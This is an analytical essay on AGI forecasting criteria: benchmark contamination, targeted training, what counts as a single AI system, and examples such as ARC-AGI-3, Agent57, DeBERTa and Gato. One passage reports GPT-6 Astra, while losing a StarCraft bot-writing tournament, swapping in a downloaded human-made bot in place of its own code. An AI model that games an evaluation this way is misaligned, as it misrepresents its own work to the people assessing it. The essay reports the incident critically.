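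Automation is making targeted training cheaper. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents new tasks of the right kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. This can produce millions of practice tasks with little human effort. If automation cut *c* from $20 million to $1 million, a general system would be the cheaper option only if the list had more than 10,000 tests. Cheaper training also means that more narrow systems will have trained for the bundle, which lowers 1/*q*, the upper limit on the strength of the evidence from a pass.

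ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not the labs intended it. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are grids of coloured cells that models receive as numbers. Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's own colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini's training data clearly included ARC material. That does not show that Google generated practice puzzles, because the material could have come from the public puzzles and the code for displaying them, which are easy to find online.

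Scores on different versions of the benchmark don't settle the question either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 33.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The drop could mean that the model had practised the older kind of puzzle, but people take about ten times as long over an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so even a system that hadn't practised might do much worse on it.

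The loop needs a program that can tell whether a solution is right. Such a program is easy to write for an exam, a programming problem or an Atari game, but difficult for a two-hour conversation with a hostile judge. For a physical model car, checking is slow and expensive. An author who wants to keep *c* high should include some tests that are hard to check automatically, even though they will cost more to run.

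### Hidden questions and new questions

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination, but outsiders then cannot check them for mistakes and have to trust whoever holds them. Using the questions also weakens the secrecy. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies that ran the models. They assumed the companies would not train on the problems, but kept a few back in case of a leak. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. A forecasting question may stay open for decades, so somebody would have to guard its hidden test questions for that long and replace any that leaked.

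An examiner can avoid most of this by writing the test after the developer has stopped changing the model, because the model cannot have trained on questions that did not yet exist. This takes a lot of work, though. GSM1k began with 2,108 problems, of which 1,375 passed the quality checks and 1,205 made the final set. A set also offers less protection with later models, which may have trained on it. The new test has to be as difficult as the old one, or the threshold will mean something different.

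Neither measure does much about practice. The newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo's study would have kept most of their advantage on a new, secret version of MMLU, because that advantage came from familiarity with the format.

To guard against practice, the examiner has to make the kind of task unpredictable. Suppose the examiner draws four tasks at random from a pool of 10,000 very different ones after the model is frozen. A developer who has prepared for half the pool has only about a 6% chance of having prepared for all four. To be certain of covering all four, the developer would have to prepare for all 10,000. At $1 million each, that would cost $10 billion, as much as the general system in the earlier example. A large pool therefore makes it expensive to train for the test, even though the system is tested on only four tasks. But someone still has to build the pool, and forecasters have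 to agree on what belongs in it.

### Limits on training data

An author can instead restrict the system's training data. Anthony did this in January 2020 in the weakly general Metaculus question, which allows fewer than ten SAT exams in that data. The general question, which opened that August, has no such limit.

The SAT limit tightly restricts training on SAT exams but allows any number of other mathematics problems, as long as they are arguably distinct from those exams. A developer could therefore meet the condition and still produce a specialist in exam mathematics by training the system on enough of these other problems.

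The limit is also very hard to enforce. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which probably include far more than ten SAT papers, and most labs don't publish their training data. A moderator who applied the limit strictly might have to reject a system that could easily pass a new SAT, only because old ones were in its training data. Ignoring the limit would change the criteria that people had forecast on. A newly written exam would protect against copying just as well, without anyone having to inspect the training data.

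### Games that nobody has seen

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to test AI systems on unfamiliar tasks. It consists of 135 small puzzle games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players are not told the rules or the goal. They have to work out both by experimenting, then win several levels of increasing difficulty.

ARC Prize hired eleven game developers to make the games. They avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. They also checked that the games differed. If a program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

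Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize summarizes this as humans being able to solve 100% of the games. This means some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the examiners divide the number of actions in a good human attempt by the number the system used, then square the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. This penalises systems that succeed by trying everything, so a low score can reflect inefficient success as well as failure.

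Only 25 of the games are public, and those are easier than the rest and deliberately different from them. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves, to show that a score on the public games means nothing. Another 55 are used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 run only on ARC Prize's own servers, where they test code submitted by competition entrants.

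A small trial shows that preparation for known games can transfer badly to new ones. ARC Prize hired researchers to write software that would help a model with three public games, then tried it on others the researchers had not seen. With the software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

At launch, the leading models scored almost nothing on the games reserved for commercial models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. In a preview competition the previous summer, a small neural network built for this kind of game had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The competition used different games, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the small network was clearly not more general than Opus. ARC Prize therefore leaves systems built for the benchmark out of its official results.

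ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 later took the lead with only 1.5%. But in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, and more with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired to make the games, had told the newsletter Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that a big lab would not solve the benchmark with money and computing power, and that solving it would take a completely new approach to AI.

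Astra's result is much better evidence of general ability than a high score on MMLU, because the hidden games were designed to differ from anything a developer could practise on. It doesn't rule out targeted training, since the format had been public since the previews in July 2025 and a lab could have generated thousands of similar games. ARC Prize asks labs whether and how they have trained on ARC, its president Greg Kamradt told Push to Talk, but it has to rely on their answers. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could come from a broad improvement, from practice on imitation games, or from both. Testing Astra on something equally unfamiliar that labs have had less reason to prepare for, such as Epoch AI's board game, would provide more evidence.

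When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it repeated its warning that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most real-world problems.

Tasks also become familiar over time. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to mostly solved in six months. Anyone writing a long-running forecasting question cannot name a task today and expect it to be unfamiliar when a strong system attempts it. The criteria would have to specify a procedure for making new tasks, who will carry it out, and who will pay for it.

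## Defining what counts as one system

A developer who finds it too expensive to train one system that passes every test could try entering a different system for each. Both Metaculus questions rule this out with a single-system clause, which requires one "unified" system to pass all four tests. But a moderator could find it hard to decide whether a chatbot that uses a chess program, or a team of 10,000 software agents, counts as one system.

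### Some system for each test, or one system for all

People often say that "AI" can already pass exams, hold a conversation and win video games. Usually they mean that for each test there is some system that passes it. It is a much stronger claim that some system passes every test. If P(*s*, *t*) means that system *s* passes test *t*, the weaker claim is

∀*t* ∃*s* P(*s*, *t*)

and the stronger one is

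∃*s* ∀*t* P(*s*, *t*)

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Only the order differs, but the order matters a great deal. Everybody has a mother, but nobody is everybody's mother.

Suppose 20 narrow programs each have a 30% chance of passing each of four tests, and all the results are independent. There is a 99.7% chance that every test will be passed by at least one program, but only a 15% chance that at least one program will pass all four. News that AI has now beaten the last test on a list may therefore be weak evidence about what any single system can do.

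Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, asked for a single system long before anyone wrote forecasting questions about AGI. Commenting on a set of psychology papers about visual processing, Newell (1973) admired the experiments but worried that they would never add up to a theory, because psychologists could explain each task separately. He blamed the lack of a "control structure", the part of a program that decides which basic operation comes next. For example, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of human memory fitted many experiments precisely, but only with a different control process made up for each task.

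One of Newell's remedies was to keep the varied collection of small tasks but build a single program to do them all. The program would have to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out, so a programmer couldn't set it up differently each time. Alternatively, he suggested writing one program to take a whole intelligence test, an idea that Bringsjord and Schimanski took up 30 years later. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), the one-program proposal occupied much of Newell's later career. It led to Soar, a general problem-solving program he worked on until his death in 1992.

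Newell wanted a theory of the human mind, not a way to recognise AGI, but his paper is useful to anyone writing a single-system clause. He noted that the same person may use radically different methods for the same task, depending on their goal and what they know. A machine that changes its method from one test to the next may therefore still be one system.

### The big switch

Anyone can make a collection of specialist programs look like one system. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes the "big switch", a technique that works on benchmarks with few problems. The program recognises which problem it faces and uses a solution its developers prepared for that problem.

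A big switch for the general Metaculus question would contain a chatbot, a robot controller, a table of exam answers and a program that writes code. A few lines of software could send each task to the right component, because the four tests look nothing alike. A question with four lettered options would go to the answer table, and a box of plastic car parts would go to the robot controller. If this combination counts as one system, the claim that four specialists can each pass one test becomes the stronger claim that one system can pass all four, although no component has learned anything new. The single-system clause adds nothing to the question unless it excludes such combinations.

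Hernández-Orallo also recommends large pools of problems and undisclosed problems, which guard against targeted training. They would also defeat the switch, because it has nowhere to send a task that its developers did not foresee. So a bundle needs a single-system clause mainly because its list of tests is short and public.

### Whether an explanation shows integration

The ban on assemblies of specialists concerns how a system is built, but moderators can rarely look inside a commercial AI system. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes white-box evaluation, in which examiners inspect the program, from black-box evaluation, in which they observe only its behaviour. He notes that white-box evaluation becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex. The Metaculus examples of unified behaviour, such as explaining an exam answer, give moderators some observable evidence of whether a system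 complies with the ban.

However, a big switch can also explain itself if its builders add a language model that can see the game screen and the specialists' output. While the game program plays, the language model describes the action without controlling it. In the exam, the language model receives each question with the letter chosen by the answer table and writes a plausible argument for that letter. A moderator would hear a fluent account in both cases.

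The requirement can also exclude systems that are integrated. Most people cannot explain how they recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright, yet we do not conclude that a separate system does these things for them. A network that learned to talk and to play games at the same time might be just as bad at explaining how it plays.

Examiners would learn more by checking whether the conversation can affect the play. They could ask the system what it will do next and see whether it does so. They could also tell it, halfway through the game, to leave the key and return to the previous room. A language model that only observes the game would fail both checks. An engineer could connect it to the controls, so that it sets the game program's goals and has access to its plans. The combined system could then follow instructions and report its next action, and it would be hard to say what kind of integration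 it still lacked.

Newell suggested that a psychologist with a large and varied set of tasks could work out which method a person used, because methods that produce the same answer take different amounts of time and memory. Examiners could also change an exam question slightly, see whether the answer and the explanation change together, and record how long each takes. This would need far more testing than a forecasting question usually provides for.

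### Four readings of "one system"

A moderator could understand "one system" in at least four ways:

- Same training method: the developers use one recipe throughout but may train a separate model for each test, as Google DeepMind did when its Agent57 learned 57 Atari games.
- Same weights: one trained model takes every test, as DeepMind's Gato did with hundreds of tasks. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.
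- Same product: everything that a company offers under one name counts as one system.
- Same agent with tools and helpers: one controller takes the instructions, keeps track of the goal and decides which tools or other agents to use.

Whether several common designs count as one system depends on which of these readings is used. In a mixture-of-experts network, each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Developers train the router and the experts together, and an expert need not correspond to a subject such as law or chess. Some products instead route whole questions, sending easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A model may also call a program that somebody else wrote, write a new program, or share the work with other agents.

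| Design | Same training method | Same weights | Same product | Same agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert routing inside a network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product that routes questions between models | If the models share a recipe | No | Yes | If one controller follows the task throughout |
| Model that calls a chess engine | No | No, since the chess skill is outside the weights | If the engine comes with the product | Yes |
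| Model that writes its own solver during the test | Yes | Yes, since the weights produced the solver | Yes | Yes |
| Team of agents | If their models share a recipe | If all are copies of one model | If the company offers them as one | If one agent directs the others |

A network that routes inputs among internal experts is easy to classify as one system, because the experts were trained together and none of them can complete a test alone, even though the routing resembles a switch.

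Counting models as one system because they share a training method is too loose. If one method produces a good exam model and a good game model, that is evidence that the method is general, which a reader might reasonably care about, but the game model still can't take the exam.

If "one system" means one set of weights, examiners with access could check for changes by comparing files. But a developer could meet this requirement by storing four separately trained networks and a switch in the same file. The requirement can also exclude a system for learning. If a system updates its weights as it works, much as a person's brain changes between exams, it will have different weights by the last test. Under Chollet's definition, this ability to learn counts toward intelligence. A sensible clause would allow changes that come from the system's own experience but forbid the developer from replacing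 the model between tests.

Under the product reading, the clause excludes almost nothing, because the company decides what to put under one name. A company can also change the rest of the product along with the model, as OpenAI did when it released Astra and updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. With both changes, Astra completed tasks on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as the company's previous setup. That figure measures the whole product, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the model.

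Treating an agent and its tools as one system is closest to how we judge people. For example, we count an accountant who uses a calculator as one accountant. The newsletter Latent Space, which tested Astra before its release, found that it could direct and evaluate other agents, including some running different models. Such a group is several systems if we count sets of weights, but one if we count an agent together with its tools. However, this definition also admits a big switch, which is a controller that chooses between tools. To exclude it, a moderator has to ask who supplied the specialist skills and whether they did so with the tests in mind.

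### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much the harness can matter. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward during a game. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

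The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. These came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra computing doesn't explain the difference. At the maximum setting, the run with the adapter cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the standard run. ARC Prize also found that runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) on the games that Astra solved both with and without it.

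If a bundle required 90% on this benchmark, the same weights would pass with one harness and fail with the other. A moderator who follows the weights reading would therefore reach two verdicts on one system. ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

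Either harness seems acceptable under the single-system clause, provided that the system uses the same one for every test. OpenAI's adapter only preserves and condenses what the model has already produced, although The Next Web's headline attributed OpenAI's score to the harness and not the model. The adapter contains no instructions for particular games and would help with almost any long task. The software that helped Claude Opus 4.6 with a variant of one game but not with another game was much more specialized.

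### Tools that a system makes and tools that it borrows

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where patrols would move. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

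From the outside, this looks very much like an assembly of specialists, but Astra wrote the specialists itself, for games it had to work out as it played. An engineer's big switch handles only the tasks the engineer listed, whereas a system that can write a new solver for each new game doesn't have that limit. ARC Prize treats these results as the "combined performance of the model and its tools", partly because the people who set the human baseline had no way to run code. That is a good reason not to compare the scores directly with human ones, but it does not make the model and its tools two systems.

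Astra also wrote its own harness for NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won on 21 September after 37,140 game turns. As far as Kenny could determine, no agent based on a language model had won before. In January, Kenny had been convinced that a model would need a carefully handmade harness, but several models struggled with the one Kenny built. This time Kenny wrote no code and did not read Astra's. Astra's harness arranged what the model saw in the terminal, let it send several actions together, handled tedious steps in code and kept its memory in files. Astra nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third.

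A moderator could count this as the work of one system on every reading except perhaps the product one, which depends on whether OpenAI offers anything similar. Nobody else supplied the specialist parts. But being one system would not be enough to meet a condition like the one for Montezuma's Revenge. That Metaculus condition requires the system to learn from the screen alone, and Kenny describes the NetHack attempt as open-book, with the game's source code available. Astra also won only one of three attempts, which leaves a lot of doubt about how reliably it could win again.

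Less than two weeks later, Astra used someone else's specialist program instead. In a tournament called StarSkirmish, each language model had an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. Kotzer (2026), in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*, reported that Astra, which was doing badly, downloaded a bot called Stardust and played it in place of its own. Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created Stardust in 2020, and it is among the best bots of its kind. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's own code and let it continue. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), McPheeters asked two days later whether Astra could avoid a record of no wins and 1,000 losses, then reported that it could not.

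If McPheeters had left Stardust in place, its results would have been a very poor guide to Astra's ability to write a StarCraft program. Finding and installing a good tool is a real skill, and often the right thing to do in ordinary work, but the tournament was testing a different skill. Similarly, a model can fairly call a chess engine if the test is to get a good move by any means, but a win would not show that the model can plan, because the engine did the planning.

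### Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits a system of coordinating agents with solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". They proved that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly, under a smooth external force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because OpenAI published the solution a few days after Astra's release, it was easy to count the proof as one of Astra's achievements by mistake.

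The computer check leaves no serious doubt that the proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, had not announced an award by early December. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, defends an "unhurried" evaluation and explains that the prize rules concern broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness. That understanding may take time, and Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported in September that mathematicians were not learning much from the proof. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

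The AGI Society used the case to point out that abilities demonstrated across several AI systems are "not necessarily" abilities that Astra has demonstrated. The order of quantifiers matters here again. Each of OpenAI's recent feats was achieved by some OpenAI model, but it doesn't follow that one model achieved them all. The Society's wording is careful. Astra might have been able to find a proof with enough time and help, but nobody has shown that it could.

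It is harder to decide whether the team that found the proof was one system. The team had about 10,000 agents working at once, which sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens to solve the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars". During the work, OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model. If one system must strictly keep the same weights throughout, the team doesn't qualify, even without considering Astra's contribution.

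The agent reading doesn't fit this case well either, because no single agent directed the work. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. In Newell's terms, people supplied part of the control structure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reflects the ambiguity, crediting AI in its headline and mathematicians at OpenAI in its summary.

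The proof is still impressive. But if a bundle included an unsolved problem in mathematics, the system being tested would have to be the whole arrangement of agents and models, and that same arrangement would have to take the other tests. It would also have to work without researchers deciding where to send the agents.

### Testing the abilities together

Unless it is read to mean only "same product", the Metaculus clause stops a developer from entering one program for the exam and another for the game. It also stops enthusiasts from combining the best results of several models. The wording does not specify which harness the system may use, whether it may call other people's programs, or whether the developer may update the model between tests.

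An author could settle most of this in advance by requiring developers to declare the model, harness, tools and helpers before the first test and use the same set throughout, with no person choosing between components. The system could use anything it made for itself during a test, but not a component that somebody had built for one of the listed tests. Even then, the clause would not exclude a single network trained only on those four tests, which is unified but still narrow.

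Another approach is to set tasks that need several abilities at once. Newell, who also proposed one program for many tasks, suggested that researchers choose a single complex task and explain all of it, so that their separate studies would have to fit together. He proposed chess, which involves perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning, though he added that "no task is universal".

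To test for AGI, examiners might give the system a model car kit with a mistake in the printed instructions, then ask it to find the mistake, finish the car and answer a judge's questions as it works. A simple switch would fail because it hands the whole task to one specialist. Its builders could connect the specialists in advance for each combination of abilities, but four abilities can combine in 11 ways (six pairs, four groups of three, and all four together), and ten can combine in 1,013. It would be better to connect every specialist to one language model that passes information between them, which takes only ten connections for ten abilities. Such a hub might do well on combined tasks. If it handled combinations its builders had not planned for, it would matter much less that its parts began as specialists.

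Failure on a combined task is harder to interpret, because any of the abilities could be at fault. Examiners can test the abilities separately as well. If a system succeeds 90% of the time at each of four separate parts, and its errors are independent, it should complete a task that needs all four about 66% of the time. A success rate of 20% would suggest that it has the abilities but cannot reliably use them together. People also get worse at assembling things while they talk, so examiners would need to measure that decline before treating a drop in the system's performance as a defect.

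The general Metaculus question contains some combined tasks. Its Turing test mixes text, images and audio, so a judge can show the system a photograph of a restaurant bill and ask how four people should split it. Building the car from instructions requires reading, vision and careful handling. The weakly general question has few combined tasks apart from an SAT that the system must read from images, so it depends more on the word "unified". That question could have included a direct test of integration, in which a judge gives the system directions in ordinary English while it plays Montezuma's Revenge.

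## Judging a pass: systems that meet every test without broad competence

Both Metaculus questions were still open in late October 2026, so no judge has yet had to decide what passing either bundle means. But AI systems have done well on other bundles that researchers intended as tests of general ability. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human score on all 57 Atari games in a standard set, Microsoft's DeBERTa beat the human average on a set of language tasks, and DeepMind's Gato attempted 604 tasks with a single set of weights. None of the three had broad competence, and each failed at least one condition that a careful author would include.

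### Every game, with a new network each time

Researchers proposed the Atari set in 2012 as a test of general competence, partly because the games were varied and partly because outside companies had made them, which kept the researchers' own biases out. The usual score for each game is

100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so random play gets 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, reported the first agent to exceed 100% on every game. Earlier agents had higher averages but failed some games completely. MuZero, for example, averaged 5,662%, with 27,469% on *Beam Rider*, but played *Venture* no better than at random.

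DeepMind's announcement, *Agent57* (2020) by Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, argues under the heading "How to measure Artificial General Intelligence?" that an average is a poor measure of generality and that an agent's worst games are more informative. At the 5th percentile of games, Agent57 scored 117% and MuZero 0.03%. DeepMind called Agent57 "a more generally intelligent agent", which is accurate under a rule that requires passing every test.

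Agent57 was a set of separate networks, one for each game. DeepMind trained them all with the same method and settings, but the network that mastered *Pitfall!* had never played *Pong*. They count as one system only under the "same training method" reading of the single-system clause. An earlier DeepMind agent, described in *IMPALA* (2018), learned all 57 games with one set of weights, and its median score was 59.7%. That agent had far less practice per game and used an older method, so the shared weights explain only part of the gap between its results and Agent57's.

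Agent57 also needed a lot of practice. It passed 51 games within 5 billion frames but took 78 billion to pass *Skiing*, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. *Montezuma's Revenge* was among the last six games, so it took more than 5 billion frames, or over 23,000 hours. That is at least 230 times the 100 hours allowed by the weakly general Metaculus question. A high score in the game also doesn't require visiting all 24 rooms.

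A count of games passed doesn't show how much practice an agent needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's score on *Alien* as about 3,100 after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. MEME, a newer agent, scored about 41,000 after only 200 million. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, that improvement in learning efficiency matters more than whether either agent eventually passes all 57 games.

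### A pass on average

SuperGLUE is a bundle of eight language tasks released in May 2019. The best model then scored nearly 20 points below people, and *SuperGLUE* (2019) predicted that the gaps would be "challenging to close". Models closed them in about 19 months, when *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported an average of 89.9, against 89.8 for people. By January 2021, a combination of several DeBERTa models had reached 90.3.

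Here are the results for the model that scored 89.9. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average.

| Task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| Whether a writer is committed to a claim (CB) | 97.4 | 96.1 | −1.3 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| Questions with several right answers (MultiRC) | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
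| Filling a gap in a news summary (ReCoRD) | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| Winograd schemas (WSC) | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | 89.9 | +0.1 |

DeBERTa beat the human score on only three of eight tasks, so it would have failed a rule that required matching that score on every task. Most of its advantage came from MultiRC, on which people did badly. Without that task, people would lead 93.1 to 91.9. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned at the time that a higher average did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task.

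*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean and puts the combined DeBERTa models below people, at 87.6 to 88.7. The order reverses because the recalculation also includes two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out, and DeBERTa was about 10 points behind people on one of them. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa's geometric mean is still higher, at 89.9 to 89.1.

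DeBERTa also did not pass as a single system, because its developers fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, training it further on examples of that task. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa without fine-tuning, giving it one worked example per task, and it scored 68.4. More than 20 points of its passing score therefore depended on fine-tuning, although its developers did not build it to answer from a single example.

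Pengcheng He and colleagues called their result a milestone toward general AI but wrote that their model, DeBERTa, was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new task with few or no examples. Its Winograd score shows that a model can meet one requirement of the Metaculus question on weakly general AI without broad competence. The question opened in January 2020 and requires 90% on schemas of this kind. Before the end of that year, DeBERTa, which almost nobody would call general, had scored 95.9%.

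### One set of weights, many poor scores

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) built a single network, Gato, to handle many kinds of task. They converted text, images, button presses and robot movements into one kind of sequence and trained Gato to predict what came next. For games and robotics, it learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents. Using the same weights for every task, Gato could chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

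Gato clearly met the single-system condition, but many of its scores were poor. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's score, it exceeded 50% on just over 450 of the 604 tasks and fell short of that on about a quarter. It matched the average human on 23 Atari games, not including Montezuma's Revenge. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or false.

Reed and colleagues also kept four tasks out of the training data to test whether training on other tasks would help Gato learn them. Gato's context window was too short for it to learn a new task from a demonstration, so they trained a smaller version further on examples. The earlier training helped on two simulated control tasks. On a navigation task, earlier training on similar tasks alone was enough. On the Atari game *Boxing*, a network with no earlier training did better than any version that had it.

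Some of Gato's training transferred to a new task, though the task was very similar to one it had already learned. All the robot recordings it was trained on showed an arm stacking a red block on a blue one. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to collect, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on those 500 demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time.

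A lesser-known agent in the same paper is a clearer example than Gato of a system that passes many tests without broad competence. Reed and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, then trained one small network on recordings of all the specialists, a technique called distillation. The network succeeded 96.6% of the time on average across the 50 tasks, but it could do nothing except move a simulated arm. The tasks were so obviously alike that no one mistook its success for general intelligence.

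### Fine-tuning a language model on the list

The four tests in each Metaculus bundle are much less alike. Defenders of the questions argue that one system that passes such different tests would have to be general enough for many others. Critics reply that the wording doesn't forbid training a system specifically for these tests. A developer could take an existing language model and fine-tune it on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and recordings of Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be one network, with no separate part for the game, and it could explain its answers. It might still be good only at tasks like these, and the extra training might make it worse at others.

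The critics are right that one set of weights does not imply generality. *Policy Distillation* (2015) describes a network that learned ten Atari games from ten specialists, with a separate output layer for each game, so it was close to ten separate programs stored in one file. Merging specialists can even improve on them. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that operates computer programs. Its developers first trained one agent on all the programs at once, but it did worse than specialists. They then trained a specialist for each program, distilled the specialists into one model and trained that model further, after which it outperformed them.

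The trick would work for the Winograd schemas in the weakly general question and probably for the SAT, if the practice problems didn't come from old SAT papers. Montezuma's Revenge is harder because of the 100-hour limit. A player would have to make the recordings, and if that player was a specialist like Agent57, a strict moderator would count its thousands of hours of play against the limit.

The conversation is harder still to prepare for, because a judge can bring up any subject. Nobody can get ready for a good Turing test by practising a short list of topics, and nobody could build Block's lookup table. The developer would have to start with a model that could already talk sensibly about almost anything. Because that model would be broad before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned version would hardly be a narrow system like Agent57, though it would be less general than its results suggested.

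For the general question, the model car is another obstacle, even for a specialist. Suppose that assembling it takes 100 steps and a failure at any step ruins the car. A robot that succeeded at each step 60% of the time, Gato's success rate at stacking blocks, would have practically no chance of finishing. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.3% of the time.

Nobody is known to have built a model just to satisfy either question. A false pass is more likely to come from an ordinary flagship model, because these models are already heavily trained for exams, programming and conversation and may pass the bundle of tests while still having large gaps elsewhere.

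### A ceiling and a floor

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, which is its ceiling. General competence also needs a floor, because whoever relies on a general system will choose the tasks and will expect it to succeed on nearly all of them. If a system succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

- the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ;
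- the chance of succeeding every time is *pᵏ*.

If a system has a 90% chance of passing a test on each independent attempt, it has a 99.99% chance of passing at least once in four attempts but a 66% chance of passing all four. The same system can therefore look almost perfect or unreliable, depending on whether the examiner requires one pass or four.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, that most people would find easy. For example, the test-taker has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

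Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest model passed fewer than one group in five. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

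These failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and only if the mistake would look absurd to a person. People also make mistakes when they answer hundreds of easy questions, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect record. But even a few mistakes matter in longer work. A system that gets each simple step right 97% of the time would complete 50 such steps without a mistake only 22% of the time.

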